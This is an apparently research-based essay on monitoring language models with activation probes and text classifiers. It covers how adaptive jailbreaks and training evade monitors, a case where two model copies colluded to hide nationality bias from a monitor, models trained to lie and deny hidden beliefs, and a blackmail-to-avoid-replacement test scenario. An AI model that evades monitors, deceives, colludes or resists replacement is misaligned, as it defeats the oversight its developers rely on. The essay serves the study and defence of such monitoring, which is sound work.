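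One reply is to state the guarantee in terms of activations, which do vary continuously. For a linear probe with the score s = wᵀx + b, moving the activation vector x by a distance of at most r changes the score by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. An alarm at threshold τ therefore survives every such move if

s − r‖w‖ > τ

The probe in the earlier example had weights (2, −1, 0.5), a vector of length 2.29. It gave the request for help breaking into a server a score of 2.2, and its probability threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 1.39. The score would have to fall by 0.81 to reach the threshold, so the alarm is guaranteed as long as the activations move by less than 0.81 / 2.29, or about 0.35.

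This calculation is exact and takes almost no computing power, but it doesn't show which texts produce activations within that distance. A developer could measure how far a sample of paraphrases moves the activations, but an attacker would look for paraphrases outside the sample that move them further. The movement can be large. In the translation experiments, a probe trained on English was little better than guessing on the same prompts in Amharic.

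A larger r doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, the activations for the harmless question about firewalls are 1.45 away from those for the server request. A probe guaranteed to raise an alarm everywhere within that distance of the server request would also flag the harmless question. Any update to the language model also changes which activations each text produces, so the developer would have to repeat the measurements each time.

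### Are probes harder to evade than text monitors?

Without proofs, developers have to rely on tests, and the published results conflict. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that activation monitors matched strong text classifiers on ordinary data and were more robust to attack at every level of access. An attacker's access could range from seeing only the model's answers to seeing the monitor's weights.

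One possible reason is that a disguised request has to get past the text monitor, but the model must still understand it to give a useful answer. The model's activations may then reveal what the text hides, but not necessarily in a form that a particular probe has learned to recognise. Finding that one kind of monitor is more robust than another also doesn't show whether either is robust enough.

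The results for Gemini are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. They cite other researchers who consider a significant reduction extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The table shows how often their monitors missed plain attacks and attacks from automated red-teaming, in which a language model plays the attacker. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on harmless conversations about security.

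| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Red-teaming attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (maximum of rolling means) | 8.6% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Similar probe, pooled with MultiMax | 8.1% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 27.6% | 6.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
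| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.0% | 33.9% | 13.1% |

Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of plain attacks, but under red-teaming the probe missed twice as many as Flash, so probes are not always harder to evade. The pooling method mattered about as much as whether the monitor used activations or text. The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest attacks, but mainly because its threshold made it flag so many conversations, including three quarters of the harmless ones.

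The red-teaming prompts were the same for every monitor, so the results don't show how often an attacker who knew about a particular monitor would evade it. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often.

The comparison also depends on how good the text monitor is. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with text monitors on answers from the same language model, with nobody trying to evade detection. They set thresholds to give a 1% false-alarm rate on calibration data. In the test, Qwen3Guard, a specialised text monitor with four billion parameters, detected 95.1% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 2.1% of safe ones. The probe with the highest detection rate detected 92.8% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 6.8% of safe ones. A probe that is less accurate without an attack has to be considerably more robust to be more accurate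 under one.

There is more agreement that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* found their errors uncorrelated. If each monitor independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But an informed attacker would search for attacks in that 1%, so errors that are uncorrelated on a fixed set of attacks may become correlated when attackers adapt.

### How Anthropic tested its two-stage system

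*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the most extensive published test of a system with a probe. Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which people tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most questions in a forbidden field. The eight target questions all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

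The programme tested four systems. The first had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The second had one classifier that judged the output together with the input. The third put a smaller classifier in front of that one to save computation. In the fourth, a linear probe screened everything and a text classifier examined what the probe flagged.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
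|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fourth system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the second and still refuses very few requests. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The vulnerability wasn't universal by the paper's standard, because nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

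The evidence that the probe made the system more robust is weaker. If the fourth system had been as vulnerable as the third, the testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, and the systems protected different models.

The absence of a known universal jailbreak is also limited evidence of robustness. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak for the third system that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. The fourth system might have similar weaknesses that 1,736 hours of testing didn't reveal.

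A separate test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, whose scores were more correlated with each other than with the probe's. The attackers hadn't faced this probe, so the test didn't measure how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

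The final system uses the combination for every exchange that the probe passes on:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives such an exchange a score of 4 and the text classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.3, so a disguise that fools only the text classifier may not be enough. But the text classifier runs only if the probe's score reaches the threshold for passing an exchange on, which is a reason to set that threshold low.

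Evading a monitor can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the earlier generation of classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less. A test should therefore measure how useful the answers are, as Anthropic's grading does, and not just count how many get through.

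### Tampering, repeated attempts and training

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues list attackers who physically alter roads or objects among the threats to perception networks. They expect such attacks to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed specifically for them. Such tampering is probably rare, because the attacker has to go to the site, leaves physical evidence, and learns little about how close a passing car's monitor came to raising an alarm. But someone who owns the same model of car could practise in private, and a single successful attack might kill people within seconds.

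A chatbot's users can easily try again within seconds, and they learn something about the monitor from each refusal. Anthropic's testers found a high-risk vulnerability in the fourth system at a rate of 1 in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had that chance of success independently, 100,000 attempts across all users would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and can pass on what works. Suspending accounts makes each further attempt harder, so it helps even when the monitor stays the same. Developers can also retrain a probe when they discover a new attack.

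Training can lead a model to evade its monitor even without an attacker. A perception network's weights usually stay fixed while it operates, and nothing rewards the network for avoiding its monitor's alarms. Developers of language models keep training them, however, and might be tempted to penalise a model whenever a probe detects misconduct. The model could then behave better, or its activations could change so that the probe misses the misconduct. Both outcomes lower the probe's score, so training doesn't distinguish between them. Guan and colleagues cite research in which probes failed because the activations obscured what the probes were meant to detect. A developer who trains against one probe should at least keep another out of training to check the result, although the change might affect both.

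Even harmless training can weaken a model's other safeguards. Guan and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests, which cut the average success rate of one known jailbreak to 2.7%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, and the rate rose to 43.6%. After this fine-tuning, jailbreaks against the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 50% of the time on average. Blocking answers that a probe flagged cut this to 4.2%, with few additional refusals of harmless requests. A probe can therefore make up for refusal training that later training has undone. But the jailbreaks weren't adapted to the probe, and the fine-tuning didn't reward the model for a low probe score.

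## Where does reading internal state fail?

Monitors can also miss harm that nobody is trying to hide. Sometimes a better monitor would catch it. In other cases the activations don't contain the information needed to detect the harm, or nobody can say which examples to label as bad.

### Errors that leave no trace

A layer can compute the same activations for two different inputs. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 outputs 2 for both (2, 4) and (1, 1), so a monitor that reads only this neuron can't tell the two inputs apart. Similarly, if a whole layer h gives h(x) = h(x′) and the network is right about x but wrong about x′, a monitor that reads only that layer must either miss the error or reject the correct answer.

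A classifier has to treat many different inputs alike, since it should call every car a car. But it can also treat inputs alike when it should distinguish them. For example, a life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van may produce much the same activations in the late layers as a real cyclist.

Wrong training labels can have a similar effect. Suppose the labels for one airport place the runway's corners a few pixels too far to the left. The network learns to repeat the mistake, so its answers match the labels and count as correct. Engineers then include the activations from these detections in the monitor's record of correct behavior, and the monitor accepts the same mistake in operation.

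Activation monitors catch some errors on familiar inputs, but the runway monitor missed four fifths of the network's errors. Evidently, many errors produce activations that are ordinary, at least by a box monitor's test.

A language model can be sincerely mistaken. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that answers wrongly about a particular event because its training data end at a certain date. They wouldn't expect a detector to notice. A model that lies may also represent the true answer, which gives a probe something to find. A mistaken model may represent only the false one, and the fact that makes it false is outside the model. (If the model represents its own uncertainty, a probe could still pick that up.)

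One remedy is to read earlier layers, which may still separate inputs that later layers merge. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered an auditor's input with the classifier's response to a different one. They tested whether a small network could detect the mismatch. With only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the network's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. The researchers suggest that the first layer holds information about the input that later layers have lost.

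Reading more layers can't help when the network never received the needed fact. A developer then has to check the answer against another source, such as a current database or a second sensor.

### One disturbance, two failures

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up. For example, if a water droplet on a camera lens hides a pedestrian, the image and the network's activations may both resemble those for an empty road. The network then reports an empty road and the monitor accepts the answer, because both depend on the same pixels. A disturbance can also make a monitor misleading. Under strong noise, the runway monitor rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

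As in the earlier example from aviation, two components that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million cases if their failures were independent. But if a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each component's failures, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often. Improving the monitor in other respects hardly changes this figure, because a monitor that failed only from the shared cause would still fail together with the other component once in 10,000 cases.

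Safety engineers therefore want a second channel that is unlikely to fail in the same event as the first. A radar doesn't depend on the camera's lens, but a second network that reads the same camera still does, however different its design.

In a language model, the training that creates a misbehaviour may also damage the internal signal that the monitor reads. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found signs of this in *Did you lie?*. They trained language models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. One model always assumed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used the feminine forms, but it denied having any information about the user's gender.

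For one of their monitors, the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers asked the model whether it had just lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.85 when written instructions produced the gender behaviour, but its median score was 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The researchers had trained a new probe for each of these models, so an outdated probe can't be the cause. They consider the result consistent with damage from the fine-tuning itself.

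The best second channel here is probably a separate language model that reads the text. Training the first model doesn't change the second one's weights. But both models read the same conversation, so a convincing forged document could mislead them both.

### Could an ideal reader do without activations?

Gao makes a more basic objection. Let O be everything that an observer can see when the monitor decides, such as the full conversation, and let Y be the property of interest. The model computes its activations A from O by a fixed function f with weights θ:

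A = f_θ(O), and therefore I(Y; A | O) = 0

The second expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the activations A reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Any alarm rule h(A) can be written as a rule on the text, h(f_θ(O)), so the best possible monitor that reads the text is at least as good as the best one that reads activations.

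Before the current monitors were built, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proved that the activations of BERT, an early language model, can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, and on that basis questioned whether probing made sense as a scientific method.

The proof is correct, but it places no limit on the text reader's ability. The rule h(f_θ(O)) contains the whole language model up to the monitored layer, so a reader who uses it must know the model's weights, including any backdoor trained into them, and repeat the model's computation.

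*Usable information* describes what a limited reader can get from data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines it as the reduction in uncertainty for a given family of predictors, V:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V is the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in V, first without the data Z and then with them. In the earlier example, text is harmful when two activations have the same sign. If half the texts are harmful, a linear probe on the two activations can do no better than assign every text a 50% probability of harm, so it gets 0 bits of usable information from them. If a later layer computes their product, a linear probe on that layer gets 1 bit, which is enough to tell whether each text is harmful. The later layer adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it puts the existing information in a form that a linear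 probe can use.

*Conditional probing* (2021) uses this idea to measure what a representation adds beyond a baseline. It accepts the proof about BERT and concludes that probing was never meant to measure ordinary information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly concludes that processing can make data more informative to a reader who has to learn from limited data.

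The audit study by Goyal and colleagues shows that adding a hidden layer can greatly reduce the labelled data a detector needs. They trained small networks to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Networks with no hidden layers reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts. Networks with one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with all the transcripts.

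But this comparison favours activations, because the text reader received only a compressed count of the words. A language model reading the full text would probably have done better. The text reader also didn't see the system prompt, the instructions that told the model to lie, while the activations presumably reflected it. The proof doesn't apply when the text reader sees less than the model did, and Gao asks researchers to state any such omission.

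Gao's own tests, which gave the text monitor all the visible text, had mixed results. On high-stakes prompts, adding activations raised detection by 26 points at the 5% setting (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 7.6 points at the 10% setting (interval −2 to 22). For agents that read hidden instructions, adding activations lowered the AUROC by 0.014 in a check on the training data, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

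However, recording activations from a model with seven billion parameters caused no measurable delay for a single request and a delay of 0.067% for a batch of eight. So even where activations add no accuracy, they can serve as a first stage of monitoring that adds little delay.

In some tests, the activations come from a different model than the one being monitored. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false reports in recordings of Gemini working as an agent. The probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which was given the recordings as input. Its AUROC was 0.979, so the evidence must have been in the recordings.

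Despite that high AUROC, the probe missed many of the recordings that contained false reports when its false-alarm rate was low. It detected 56.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, so they would be higher for whole recordings.

### What counts as deception?

Training a probe for deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so neither a false statement alone nor a misleading habit qualifies.

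They illustrate the difference with animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical.

A language model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may simply be responding to the name. If researchers label its wrong answers as deception and train a probe on them, the probe may learn to detect that response and miss a model that plans its deception.

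Role-play is another difficulty, because many tests get a model to lie by giving it a role. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When DeepMind researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. It also nearly always stopped role-playing when told to. MASK counts the answer to the President as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

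A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had difficulty getting it to contradict this. If Gemini accepted the claim, its statement "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, requested only a letter, and said the correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because it disclosed this, the wrong answer was probably not an attempt to deceive the user.

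Perception researchers have this problem much less often, because they can usually measure the correct answer, such as the position of a runway. It can still arise when a monitor learns from recorded handovers in a self-driving car. A handover label records that control changed hands, not whether the perception network was wrong, so the monitor may learn to recognise roadworks, where handovers are common, instead of the network's errors.

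### What deception probes have learned

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an influential probe in 2025, trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. Apollo reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of deceptive answers.

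They then tested Apollo's method and others more broadly. For prompted lying, they used 31 language models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under instructions that encouraged honesty or lying. Detection generally improved with the model's capability. For trained lying, they used 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour such as inventing citations or deliberately failing at maths. The table gives medians, and its results for prompted lying come from the same two Qwen models. The last method uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, put to the model after a possible lie, and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

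| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

At its chosen threshold, the probe based on Apollo's method did hardly better than guessing on trained lying. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so some of the signal remained and the threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers had set the threshold using ordinary harmless answers, as a developer would have to in practice.

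A language model that read both the written reasoning and the answers did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured it, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They had little choice, because showing that a model is lying requires evidence of what it believes, and finding that evidence is already a form of lie detection.

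Probes may fail to transfer because they learn something that merely accompanies lying. Suppose one activation is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and another is 1 when the model follows instructions and −1 when it doesn't. In the training data, all the true answers follow instructions and all the false ones break them. A probe with weights (1, 2) gives the true answers a score of 3 and the false ones −3, which separates them perfectly. In the test data, the true answers break an instruction and the false ones follow it. The true answers then score 1 − 2 = −1 and the false ones −1 + 2 = 1, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.

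von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confusions in eight published probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count a character's false answer as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it. Smith and colleagues might call some of these answers role-play, but a user would be misinformed either way.

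The table shows the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first test, each answer came with the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. In the third, every correct answer broke a formatting instruction, for instance by using the wrong brackets, and every wrong answer obeyed it.

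| Probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answers break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, about 130,000 paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

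The DolusChat probe barely changed when the prompts were the same, but it ranked nearly every answer the wrong way round in the formatting test. It had the largest training set of all the probes, so more training data alone doesn't prevent this kind of error.

Better training data is the most promising remedy. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, sometimes with an instruction to give the false answer, so that the true answer was not always the obedient one. The probe also did well on the characters, which were not in its training data. Its perfect score in the formatting test is less surprising, because the researchers had designed the training data to remove that confusion. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect in the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a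 character's prompt.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are even harder to detect. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but managed only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. Spontaneous lies made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers for the smaller of two Llama models, so an overall score would obscure the weakness. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on the instructed lies and 0.61 on the spontaneous ones would have about 0.95 overall.

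Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lie, with average AUROC falling from 0.99 to 0.67. For detectors that read hidden layers, training on more examples of the original kind slightly lowered results on the new kinds. These detectors may have been fitting the details of one situation more closely.

A probe that tracks a correlate can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak hope, that lie detectors will help auditors alongside other tools, and a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. An auditor choosing which of 10,000 conversations to read first may not mind if a probe responds to misbehaviour in general. But no current probe could justify 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods.

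### Harm outside the conversation

Some harms exist only across many cases. Suppose a model recommends loans for 70% of one group of applicants and 50% of another with similar finances. Each decision may look defensible, and the activations from any single decision don't contain the 20-point gap. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues used auditing networks to estimate such gaps for 1,650 small classifiers. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so estimating it mostly requires collecting enough outputs.

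Harm can also be split between models. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another made decisions based on the summaries. Training rewarded them for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first copy learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Monitoring that copy would show a harsh summary, and monitoring the second would show a reasonable decision about a weak application. An attacker can similarly request each part of a malicious program from a different account.

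In other cases the harm depends on a fact the model doesn't have. A security tester with permission and an intruder can send identical requests. The model then computes the same activations for both, so a probe has to give both the same score. Similarly, a drone's camera may show a flat, empty roof without showing whether the roof can bear the drone's weight.

The remedy is to use evidence from outside the conversation, such as an account's history, links between accounts, or proof that a tester has permission. Anthropic listed offline monitoring and access controls alongside real-time classifiers in its plan for protecting its most capable models.

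Those other layers can fail too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had written in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people attacked the system. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

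The review was possible because Anthropic still had the transcripts, which any newer model can reread.

### Asking the model, or translating its activations

A developer can also ask the model to judge its own conversation, as in Anthropic's self-assessment method from October 2026. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method reportedly flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. This figure measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both miss. Because misuse is rare, nearly all the alarms at that setting would be false, so the method would suit a first stage of screening but not a final decision.

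Self-assessment needs no labelled examples, and the model can explain its verdict, which a probe can't. Its main weakness is that a jailbreak that gets the model to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. The Did-You-Lie results suggest this risk is real. When true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, the probe usually ranked the true ones as more deceptive, perhaps because the model was still in character when it judged them.

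*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a variant that may reduce this problem. The researchers asked Chinese models trained to give false answers on politically sensitive subjects whether their last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements. In a second version, they presented the response as the work of a different model. This version doesn't require the model to report faults in its own response, but training that changed the model's knowledge would still affect both versions.

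Natural language autoencoders translate activations into text, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built them from two copies of the language model. The first receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards both for a close match, which they measure by the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers:

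FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The autoencoders reached values between 0.6 and 0.8. They are best known for checking whether a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. In one test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the remark that this felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach) reports that the method found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

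Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked the method indirectly. They compared tests with real use, rewrote tests to make them more realistic, and changed the activations directly. Measured awareness rose and fell as they predicted, even when the model's text rarely mentioned a test.

Another experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects Claude's output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often.

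The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers established this for claims about the text, which they could check, but it is unknown whether it also holds for claims about the model's beliefs.

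The label problem therefore remains when somebody has to interpret a description. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without noting the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. That seems reasonable, but another reader of the same descriptions might have labelled Claude's behaviour a lie.

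Such a tool is better suited to investigations than to live monitoring. It needs a second large model to write a paragraph for every activation vector it examines, whereas a linear probe needs one multiplication per neuron. False alarms can also accumulate across tokens, as they do over an agent's steps, because the researchers counted a transcript as test-aware if the description of any of the 50 tokens they examined indicated a test. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.
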